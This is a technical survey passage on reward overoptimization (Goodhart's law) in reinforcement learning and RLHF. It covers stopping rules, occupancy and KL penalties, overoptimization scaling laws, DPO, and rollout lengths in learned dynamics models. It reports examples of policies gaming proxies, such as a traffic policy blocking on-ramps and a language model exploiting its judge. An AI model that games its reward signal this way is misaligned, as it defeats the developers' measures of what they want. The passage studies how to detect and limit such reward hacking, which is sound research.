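One commenter on the authors' blog post about the work, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, guessed that the rule would stop training "so early as to be useless". The commenter imagined a policy that plays the video game Mario and earns points for moving right. At first, training makes the character more likely to fall into a pit because it now reaches one. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first, then fall once the policy learned to jump. To protect every reward that early training improves, the engineer would have to stop before the first obstacle.

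The reply conceded part of this but pointed out that the rule protects only rewards within θ of the proxy, which can exclude perverse ones such as a reward for falling into pits. That is correct, and a rule that loses 10 to 44% is far from useless. But the rule was given the exact angle in the experiments. An engineer who knew only that the true reward lies within 80 degrees of the proxy would have to stop after a turn of 10 degrees, which would make the commenter's objection nearly right.

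John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that the rule addresses the wrong kind of error. If a proxy were within ε of the true value everywhere, maximizing it would lose at most 2ε of true value. Real proxies fail because they are roughly right in familiar conditions and completely wrong elsewhere, as when a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. One of the paper's authors answered that the angle gives every state-action pair equal weight, however rarely a policy visits it, so two rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour can still have a large angle between them. The theorem therefore survives the objection, but θ becomes very hard to find. An angle estimated from the greenhouse records would miss the model's error about shut vents. If the estimate of θ is too small, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. The author acknowledged that many of the numbers the method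 needs are "quite hard to approximate".

The rule uses occupancies, which the engineer has to estimate from rollouts in a large problem, and noise in the estimates makes the rule stop too soon. Suppose occupancies are scaled to add up to 1 and two successive policies are 0.02 apart. She estimates each policy's occupancies from 1,000 independent samples, spread thinly over many state-action pairs. Sampling error alone would make two identical policies look about 0.045 apart, and it raises the measured distance between these two to about 0.049. The proxy gain per unit of distance then looks 2.4 times smaller than it is. A step taken exactly along the proxy direction appears to be 66 degrees away from it, so with θ = 30° she would stop.

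The theorem also assumes that only the reward is wrong, but in the greenhouse, the learned dynamics model mispredicts what happens next. This makes its predicted occupancies wrong too, and the angle between two rewards doesn't account for those errors.

Karwowski and colleagues also suggest using the rule to decide when to pause training and gather more information, rather than when to end it. When training reaches the limit, the engineer collects true rewards, improves the proxy, reduces θ and resumes training.

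### A penalty instead of a stop

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r over the states and actions that an existing policy, the base policy, visits. They assume nothing about other states and actions. An engineer has a better chance of measuring this correlation.

Their method penalizes the chi-squared divergence between the new policy's occupancy and the base policy's. With both occupancies scaled to add up to 1 and written as μ, this is

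χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base.

The division makes it expensive to visit places where the base policy rarely goes. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²],

where both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy. For example, let r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. The penalty is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain of 0.3 or less guarantees nothing.

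This is close to the angle rule. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so r = 0.8 corresponds to θ = 36.9°, and √(1 − r²) is sin(θ). The bound is positive only when the proxy gain per unit of √χ² exceeds sin(θ), which is Karwowski and colleagues' condition with a different measure of distance. Here the distance is measured from the base policy rather than the previous checkpoint, and each state-action pair is weighted by how often the base policy visits it. That change answers much of Wentworth's objection. If the old controller never shut the vents on a hot afternoon, a policy that does so has infinite divergence from it, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy.

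Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy to maximize proxy return minus σ√(1 − r²)·√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, instead of stopping when the bound starts to fall. The base policy has no penalty, so the best policy under this objective can't have a lower true return than the base policy, though the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement.

Limits on optimization usually compare the actions two policies choose in each state, often by KL divergence. Over many steps, small differences in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy chose similar actions, yet it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Comparing the policies' occupancy, or how often they visit each state-action pair, captures this difference but is harder to compute.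 Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a second network to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs and estimate the divergence from its output.

They tested the method on five tasks whose proxies had known flaws. In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed, and a policy trained on it alone blocked the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

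| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
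| Chatbot responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in every task. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic policy. For the chatbot, each response is a single action, so occupancy and action penalties are the same, and the small difference comes from using chi-squared instead of KL.

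Laidlaw and colleagues found the best strength for each penalty by measuring true reward, and each penalty's figure is the result at that strength. An engineer without those measurements would have to set the strength from r, and estimating r requires true rewards for at least a sample of the base policy's behavior. For the greenhouse, the old controller's records could supply these rewards if the records include crop values and fuel bills.

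## How far may a policy move from its starting point?

Developers of language models have long used a simpler limit than the occupancy penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues. They track the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and stop training when the divergence reaches a chosen number of nats, called the divergence budget. The reward model was usually trained on responses from the starting model or a similar one, so its scores are most reliable when the policy stays close to that model.

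The KL divergence takes little compute to estimate. The developer samples responses from the current policy and, for each token (a word or part of a word), subtracts the log-probability under the starting model from the log-probability under the current one. Summing these differences over each response and averaging the sums over many responses gives the estimate. If the difference averages 0.05 nats per token and responses run to 200 tokens, the divergence is 10 nats. A policy that learns to write longer answers therefore reaches a limit on divergence sooner, even if the average difference per token stays the same.

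The developer can also penalize divergence during training, rather than stopping at a fixed total K, by maximizing the proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence. The policy then settles where one more nat of divergence would raise the proxy reward by λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this penalty in its standard recipe for training on human preferences. Either way, the developer has to choose K or λ.

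### Two curves from 2022

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of where the true objective peaks. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human labellers. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses with a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and labelled the response with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. These models are small by current standards, but later work still uses the design.

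The gold score turned out to follow a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's score set to zero, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two optimizers. Roughly, α is the rate of early gain from optimization, and β is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The second curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it is probably inaccurate very close to the starting policy.

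The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (α/(2β) is the distance at the peak, not the maximum score, as a caption in the paper states.) For reinforcement learning the derivative is α − β ln d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β times that distance. If optimization continues past the peak, the gain falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

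The reinforcement learning peak is hard to locate precisely, but missing it slightly loses little of the gain. Suppose α/β is 3. The peak is then at d = e², a KL divergence of about 55 nats. A developer who estimated the ratio as 3.3 would set a budget of 99 nats and lose 5.5% of the peak gain. An estimate of 2.7 would give a budget of 30 nats and lose 3.7%, so underestimating the ratio and stopping somewhat early loses less than overestimating it by the same amount.

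Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then found that it also fitted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. As the proxy reward model grew, β shrank smoothly and α for reinforcement learning hardly changed, so larger reward models gave later and higher peaks. A developer could use these trends to predict the peak for a large reward model from experiments with small ones.

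All of this requires gold scores, because α and β come from fitting the gold curve. A developer without a gold model would have to pay people to judge responses from policies at several distances from the starting point, on enough prompts to average out a lot of noise. The table shows how the best-of-n answer to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", changed with n.

| Candidates | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
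|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score goes up and down several times, and the smooth curve appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also rates the pothole above the sponge, even though the sponge is the right answer. A budget that maximizes the gold score is only as good as the gold model, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover the mismatch between labels and what people actually want.

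### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

In the same experiments, Gao and colleagues trained policies with several strengths of KL penalty. Stronger penalties made the divergence level off sooner. But at any given divergence, the gold score was the same for every penalty strength, so the penalty affected the gold score much as stopping early would. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their other runs, though they warned that the result might depend heavily on the training settings.

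A much newer experiment supports these findings. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge, with the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. The policy eventually exploited the judge with no penalty and at every penalty weight they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1). This result covers only weights up to 0.1, and a heavy enough penalty would prevent the exploitation because it would barely let the policy move.

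The strongest evidence that a KL penalty does more than stop training early comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to follow instructions, stopped every run early according to its win rate on the training prompts, and had GPT-4.1 Nano compare the results with reference answers. If the penalty only stopped training early, it should have added little to these runs, which were already stopped early. The table gives win rates in percent.

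| Size of Qwen 2.5 model | Starting policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty added between 4 and 9 points. Some of that gain may come from tuning, because Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength, while the runs without a penalty had no such setting. The last column shows their own method, which does not limit divergence. It penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where they argue the proxy is more often wrong.

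They also found that the route a policy takes can matter, as well as how far it moves. In a summarization task with a gold reward model, they periodically reset the penalty's reference point to the current policy. This raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight they tried matched it. In theory, repeated resets lead to the same optimal policy as a single weaker penalty, so the difference must come from the path training takes. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the two methods tied at about 82%.

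A budget in nats also doesn't account for direction, which mattered more than distance in Wahi's example of three worthless outputs. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares a KL penalty with a method that keeps the policy to responses like those in the reward model's training data. That method avoided overoptimization even at larger divergences than those at which policies with a KL penalty began to fail. A KL budget therefore has to be small enough to be safe in the worst direction the optimizer is likely to take.

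Many developers now omit the KL penalty when a rule can check the answer, as in mathematics. Ackermann and colleagues cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, but note that Kimi's developers kept the penalty for stability. Ackermann and colleagues consider omitting it riskier when a reward model or a judge supplies the score. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL limit as a "last-resort hedge" that contains the damage from a bad proxy without fixing the proxy. That seems right, and the same is true of most stopping rules.

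### Overoptimization without a reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. The policy that maximizes reward r minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ can be found by multiplying π₀'s probability for each response by e^(r/λ) and rescaling. Any policy π therefore implies a reward of λ ln(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy to make this implied reward higher for the preferred response in each pair than for the other.

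In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs when there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each method and size, they tried seven values of λ and evaluated four intermediate checkpoints and the final model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

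For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model diverged furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. IPO kept the divergence lower, and its win rate with the largest model declined little or not at all. With 256 posts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the general shape is more reliable than the exact position of any peak.

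The usual training statistics would not have helped anyone choose a stopping point. For DPO and SLiC, the loss and the implied reward's accuracy in ranking pairs had little relation to the win rate. For IPO, the relation was weak across model sizes and absent among models of the same size.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the preference data, which doesn't fully determine the policy. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt and the data contain two conflicting judgments, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. If the starting policy gives those two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the new policy does too. The loss is therefore the same whether the new policy gives each of them 50% or gives each of them 0.1% and puts the remaining 99.8% on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share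 of possible responses, so training can move a lot of probability to unjudged ones without changing the loss. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports earlier findings that methods that collect new responses during training also overoptimize, although they perform better at the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. The two curves put the peak in different places when fitted to the same early data, so a developer who extrapolates from the first few checkpoints will get a budget that depends on which curve she picks.

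### Setting the budget from the amount of data

More comparisons should make a better reward model, which should allow a larger budget. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but they found no clean law for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes such a law.

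Their model reduces training to choosing from a list. There is a large set of possible responses, and the gold reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p. The developer has M comparisons between pairs that somebody chose without knowing the rewards. The starting policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so it earns μ on average. The trained policy picks after seeing the comparisons, and its average divergence from the starting policy is at most K. Then, however the developer uses the data,

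gain over the starting policy ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The proof has two short halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality: if P and Q are probability distributions and f is any function, the average of f under P is at most KL(P‖Q) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under Q. Take P to be the trained policy, Q the starting policy and f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the starting policy R is normally distributed, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. This gives

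t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing the best value, t = √(2K)/σ, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the number of comparisons, whatever the budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one that wasn't compared yields μ on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The 1 accounts for the option of settling for an average response. The smaller of the two limits applies, and both hold for noisy labels as well as perfect ones.

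For example, let p = 0.01 and M = 100,000, so ln(1 + 2pM) is 7.6. A budget of 2 nats limits the gain to 2 standard deviations. A budget of 7.6 nats raises the limit to 3.9, and larger budgets can't raise it further. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise developers to let K grow in proportion to ln(pM). If the constant of proportionality is 1, doubling the number of comparisons adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, to the budget, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.3 nats. Here, doubling the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by only 0.17 standard deviations.

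The first weakness of the advice is that the bound levels off but never falls, so it shows that a budget beyond ln(1 + 2pM) is useless, not that it does harm. The proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, and a larger budget for optimizing that proxy never lowers the expected gold score. Overoptimization happens only because real reward models estimate gold reward less accurately, especially for unfamiliar responses. The warning against larger budgets is sensible, but it comes from experience with real reward models and not from the theorem.

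The second is that the theorem leaves a wide range for the point where gains run out. Aouad and colleagues prove that some choice of comparisons and starting policy achieves gains of the same general form, but with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). In the example, the new term is 1.5 nats instead of 7.6, and doubling the data adds only 0.35 nats. The two bounds differ there by a factor of about 2.3, though they are within the factor of √2 that the paper reports when p is close to 1 or M is very large.

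### What the tests covered

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt, giving 300,000 comparisons. The team trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n, with n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), to 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy.

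For the smallest proxy with perfect labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns to extra data therefore diminish rapidly. The √(ln M) fit also held when random noise changed a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the exponential weighting used in soft best-of-n.

The case for √(ln M) over plain ln M is much weaker. With the smallest proxy, ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than √(ln M) did (for best-of-n, 95.4% against 95.1%). The square root had a statistically significant advantage only for the two larger proxies with perfect labels. This is unsurprising, because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

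The difference would matter for the budget, though. If the gold score grows with √K up to the peak, a peak height proportional to √(ln M) implies a budget proportional to ln M, which would roughly double over the range tested. A height proportional to ln M would instead imply a budget proportional to (ln M)², which would roughly quadruple.

The fits describe the peak's height, not the divergence at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the advice about K. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training and human preferences to future work, and both of their optimizers choose among responses that a fixed model has already written. Reinforcement learning typically moves the policy much further in KL divergence for the same improvement, so a KL limit from these experiments would not carry over to it. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest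 dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied ones.

A developer can't compute K from the formula either, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. At most, she could find one peak with gold scores and adjust from there. If a reward model trained on 50,000 comparisons peaked at 6 nats under best-of-n, she might try 6.7 nats after collecting 50,000 more. She would have to keep the rest of the setup fixed, because the reward model's training method and the policy can also move the peak. In experiments with *APLOT* (2025), a method for training more robust reward models, every proxy was trained on 40,000 comparisons. With one of the policies, the gold scores of several standard proxies levelled off or declined beyond 2 nats, while the APLOT proxy's was still rising at the largest budget tested. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy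 RLHF* (2025) describes training runs without a KL penalty in which a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model overoptimized severely at divergences that both a smaller and a larger Pythia model reached without immediate collapse.

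## How many steps should be simulated in a learned dynamics model?

An engineer who trains a policy in a learned dynamics model has to choose how many steps each rollout runs, as well as a divergence budget. The model's errors build up over long rollouts. Short rollouts stay close to real states but leave out most of an action's later effects.

### How errors build up

The greenhouse model predicts the next hour from the current one, then uses that prediction as the input for the hour after. Suppose every prediction adds an error of 0.1 degrees to the indoor temperature, always in the same direction. If 90% of an existing error carries over to the next hour, the total levels off at about 1 degree. If all of it carries over, the total reaches 5 degrees after 50 hours. If existing errors grow by 10% an hour, the total reaches 116 degrees in the same time.

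The policy compounds the model's errors because it reacts to the predicted temperature. If the model predicts too low a temperature one afternoon, the policy may shut the vents, and the model then has to make its next prediction in a situation that the records don't cover.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) bounds the effect of model error on returns. It measures error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model's distribution over next states is on average within ε of the real one at every step, the distributions of simulated and real states are at most tε apart after t steps. Discounting these bounds by a factor of γ per step and adding them up gives γε/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900ε for γ = 0.99.

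This guarantee is very weak. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 100 in total. With a model error of only 0.01 per step, the predicted return from full-length rollouts can exceed the true return by 198 and still satisfy the bound, even for the policy that collected the data.

### Starting from real states

A branched rollout starts from a state that the real system visited and runs the current policy in the model for k steps, so the length of the simulation doesn't depend on the length of the task. For example, two years of hourly greenhouse records contain about 17,500 possible starting points. Thousands of five-hour simulations from these points can cover every season, and each is too short for large errors to build up.

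Janner and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea, model-based policy optimization (MBPO). It works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of seven neural networks to all the real data so far. Each network learns from a different random resample and predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy and store the result.
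3. Draw 400 stored states and simulate k steps from each, picking one of the seven networks at random for every step.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the simulated data, then go back to step 2. Refit the networks at regular intervals, typically after 1,000 real steps.

The number of policy updates is a separate setting from k. The updates use soft actor-critic, a standard method that also trains a value function to estimate the future return after an action. MBPO keeps collecting real data as the policy changes, but the greenhouse engineer cannot do this while she has only the old controller's records.

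### Why the first bound recommends no simulation

Janner and colleagues' first bound for branched rollouts uses two error terms. The model error ε_m applies to states visited by the policy that collected the data. The policy shift ε_π is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between that policy's actions and the current policy's. After some simplification, the true return is at least the branched return minus

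[2r_max/(1 − γ)] · [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + 2ε_π + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)],

where r_max is the largest possible reward. The first term in the second bracket arises because an older policy chose the starting states. It shrinks as k grows, because the current policy then controls more of the trajectory. The last term is the accumulated model error.

Adding one step to a rollout of length k lowers the first term by γᵏε_π and raises the last by ε_m + 2ε_π. Since γᵏ is at most 1, the increase is always at least twice the decrease. The best k is therefore 0, even for a model that is perfect on its training distribution. This result comes from the 2ε_π in the last term, which reflects the assumption that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes.

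To see whether real models behave like that, Janner and colleagues trained models on one policy's data, kept optimizing the policy, and measured the models' errors on the later versions. The errors did grow with the shift, but more slowly for models with more training data. They therefore replaced ε_m + 2ε_π with ε_m′, the model error under the current policy. The amount to subtract becomes

[2r_max/(1 − γ)] · [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′].

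One more step now lowers the first term by γᵏε_π and raises the second by ε_m′, so it helps as long as γᵏε_π > ε_m′. Setting the two sides equal and solving for k gives

k ≈ ln(ε_π/ε_m′) / ln(1/γ).

In an illustrative case with γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, a model error of 0.05 gives about 69 steps, an error of 0.09 gives about 10, and an error of 0.1 or more gives none.

The formula gives longer rollouts for a larger policy shift. As the policy changes, the starting states become less relevant, so it takes more simulated steps to reach the states the new policy would visit. In practice, ε_m′ also grows with the shift. If it rises by c for each unit of shift, simulation can help only when c is below 1, and the first bound in effect sets c to 2.

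The formula compares rollout lengths using bounds that are too loose to guarantee anything, so it is unsuitable for calculating k for a real system. In the 69-step example, with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible return is 100, but the refined bound allows an error of about 1,690, compared with 2,000 for no simulation.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out another mismatch, which is that the bounds suit environments with random transitions, but Janner and colleagues ran their experiments in deterministic ones. The total variation distance between two deterministic predictions is 1 whenever they differ, however slightly. Fan and Ramadge fixed this by using a distance that depends on how far apart the predicted states are, and proved that branching still reduces the error.

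### The lengths that worked

Janner and colleagues tuned k separately for each task. Each task involves a simulated machine in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that stands in for the real world. An epoch is a fixed number of steps in MuJoCo.

| Task | Simulated steps, k |
|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, HalfCheetah, Walker2d | 1 throughout |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1, rising to 15 between epochs 20 and 100 |
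| Ant (four legs) | 1, rising to 25 between epochs 20 and 100 |
| Humanoid | 1, rising to 25 between epochs 20 and 300 |

With these settings, MBPO did as well on Ant after 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic, which uses no model, did after 3 million. On Hopper it learned from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time.

The researchers also tried fixed rollout lengths on Hopper. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit and were hard to beat. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The policy showed little sign of exploiting the model when rollouts were short. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated on Hopper, and the model tended to underestimate real returns across the tasks. This suggests that short rollouts help limit exploitation, but the constant supply of fresh real data probably helped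 too.

### Ending a rollout where the model is unsure

A schedule gives every rollout at a given point in training the same length, although the model's accuracy may vary widely between states. In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) instead stop each rollout when the predictions of the networks in the ensemble differ too much. Their algorithm, MACURA, otherwise resembles MBPO.

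MACURA measures disagreement by comparing the networks' predictions in pairs. For each pair, it constructs a normal distribution midway between the two predictions, calculates the KL divergence of each prediction from that distribution, and averages the two divergences. It then averages the results over all pairs. If two networks predict 24 and 26 degrees, each with a standard deviation of 1 degree, their disagreement is 0.5. If they predict 24 and 34 degrees with the same standard deviation, it is 12.5.

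MACURA sets the threshold using the first step of each rollout, which starts from a real state, where the model should be most accurate. It takes the 95th percentile of disagreement after that step, averages it over all rounds of simulation so far, and multiplies it by a scaling factor ξ. A rollout ends when its disagreement reaches the threshold, and MACURA discards the step that crossed it. No rollout exceeds ten steps, because small errors can add up even if each step stays below the threshold.

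MACURA learned faster than MBPO on most of the MuJoCo tasks and often reached higher final returns. Part of the difference came from exploration, because only MACURA added random noise to its real actions in the main comparison. A carefully tuned MBPO with the same kind of noise could match it on some tasks. But when neither method used noise, MACURA was still ahead on most of them.

The scaling factor ξ needs tuning. The policy exploited the model's errors when ξ was too large, and training also became unstable when it was too small, probably because the simulated data covered too narrow a range of states and the value function overfitted to it. Frauenknecht and colleagues call the method easy to tune, and a fairly broad range of values worked on Humanoid. But the values they chose ranged from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper, so a setting from one system may be far off for another.

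The choice of disagreement measure matters too. An earlier method, M2AC, compares one randomly chosen network with the others merged into one. On a simulated pendulum, this measure was low near the upright position, even though the model was badly wrong there. When MACURA used this measure, training on Humanoid went well at first and then collapsed. Any ensemble measure can also miss an error that all the networks share, which might happen if none was trained on data from a hot afternoon with the vents shut.

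A successor to MACURA removes the need for a ten-step cap by keeping a running total of the damage. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) introduce Infoprop, which estimates how much doubt about the real next state would remain for someone who knew only the simulated one. If the networks agree perfectly, no doubt remains. Infoprop ends a rollout when either of two things happens:

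- one step loses more information than 99% of the model's predictions on real data do;
- the total loss exceeds 100 times the loss of a very precise prediction, one at the 1st percentile.

A rollout made entirely of such precise steps can last 100 steps, while one that loses five times as much information per step has to end after 20. Infoprop also removes the randomness in each prediction that comes from disagreement among the networks. MBPO and MACURA pass that randomness on to the next step.

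On Hopper, Infoprop allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps whose states stayed close to the real distribution, while the states in MBPO's 11-step rollouts had already spread widely. Infoprop did at least as well as MACURA on several tasks, but its training on Humanoid was unstable, probably because the value function overfitted. Better simulated data therefore did not guarantee a better policy.

### When rollouts are too short

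Fan and Ramadge's bound on the error is always lower for shorter rollouts, but they warn against making rollouts as short as possible. MuJoCo tasks typically reward speed and penalize effort. A policy that maximizes only the immediate reward makes no effort, since the speed comes later. In the greenhouse, such a policy would never turn on the heating, because the fuel bill comes tonight and the crop is worth money only weeks later. Fan and Ramadge suggest an average length of about ten steps as a reasonable balance for the MuJoCo tasks. For γ = 0.99, that reduces the multiplier on model error from 9,900 to 900.

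MBPO can use single-step rollouts because its value function estimates everything that happens after the rollout ends. This works only if the estimate is right. After a simulated step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the method sets the value of action a in s to

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

Each update uses the value of the next state, s′, to correct the value of s. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that some states can appear only at the end of a k-step rollout, because no policy can reach them from the recorded data in fewer steps. Training uses the values of these states without ever correcting them.

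For example, if rollouts last five hours, an indoor temperature of 50 degrees might be reachable only in the fifth hour. The training data will then never include the model's predictions about the plants at 50 degrees. If the value function overestimates that state, the policy will learn to reach it, and the overestimate will spread to the states leading to it.

Sims and colleagues showed the effect by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics in methods that learn from fixed records, simulate short rollouts and subtract a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. The methods failed completely on most tasks, although perfect dynamics should have improved them. They failed because a perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanished. On one task the value estimates grew so large that only simulated rewards of around 100 million could have justified them, but the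 actual rewards stayed below 10.

In a small test environment, correcting the values at these edge states alone fixed the problem. The general remedy, RAVL, lowers value estimates for unfamiliar states and actions, and it worked with both learned and perfect dynamics. MBPO is probably less prone to this problem because its policy also acts in the real environment. If the policy heads for an overrated state, it reaches that state, and later rollouts can start from there. The greenhouse engineer has no such correction, so a short rollout limit could give her a false sense of safety.

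### Long rollouts that succeed

Longer rollouts make the estimated return depend less on the value function. With H simulated steps, the estimate is the sum of H discounted rewards plus γᴴ times the estimated value of the last state. If γ = 0.99 and the value function overestimates the last state by 100 euros, the error adds 95 euros to the estimated return after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and less than 1 after 512. But the model's errors also accumulate over more steps, so a longer rollout improves the estimate only if the simulated rewards are more reliable than the value function.

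Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, made this work with fixed records. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, routinely simulates 64 to 512 steps and has no penalty for uncertainty. Several things take the place of a short limit:

- A rollout still ends when the ensemble disagrees too much, with a threshold based on the disagreement found in the recorded data. There is no low cap on its length.
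- Each rollout uses a single model from the ensemble throughout, so the policy practises in many slightly different but consistent worlds.
- The policy has a memory, which lets it work out from experience which of those worlds it is in.
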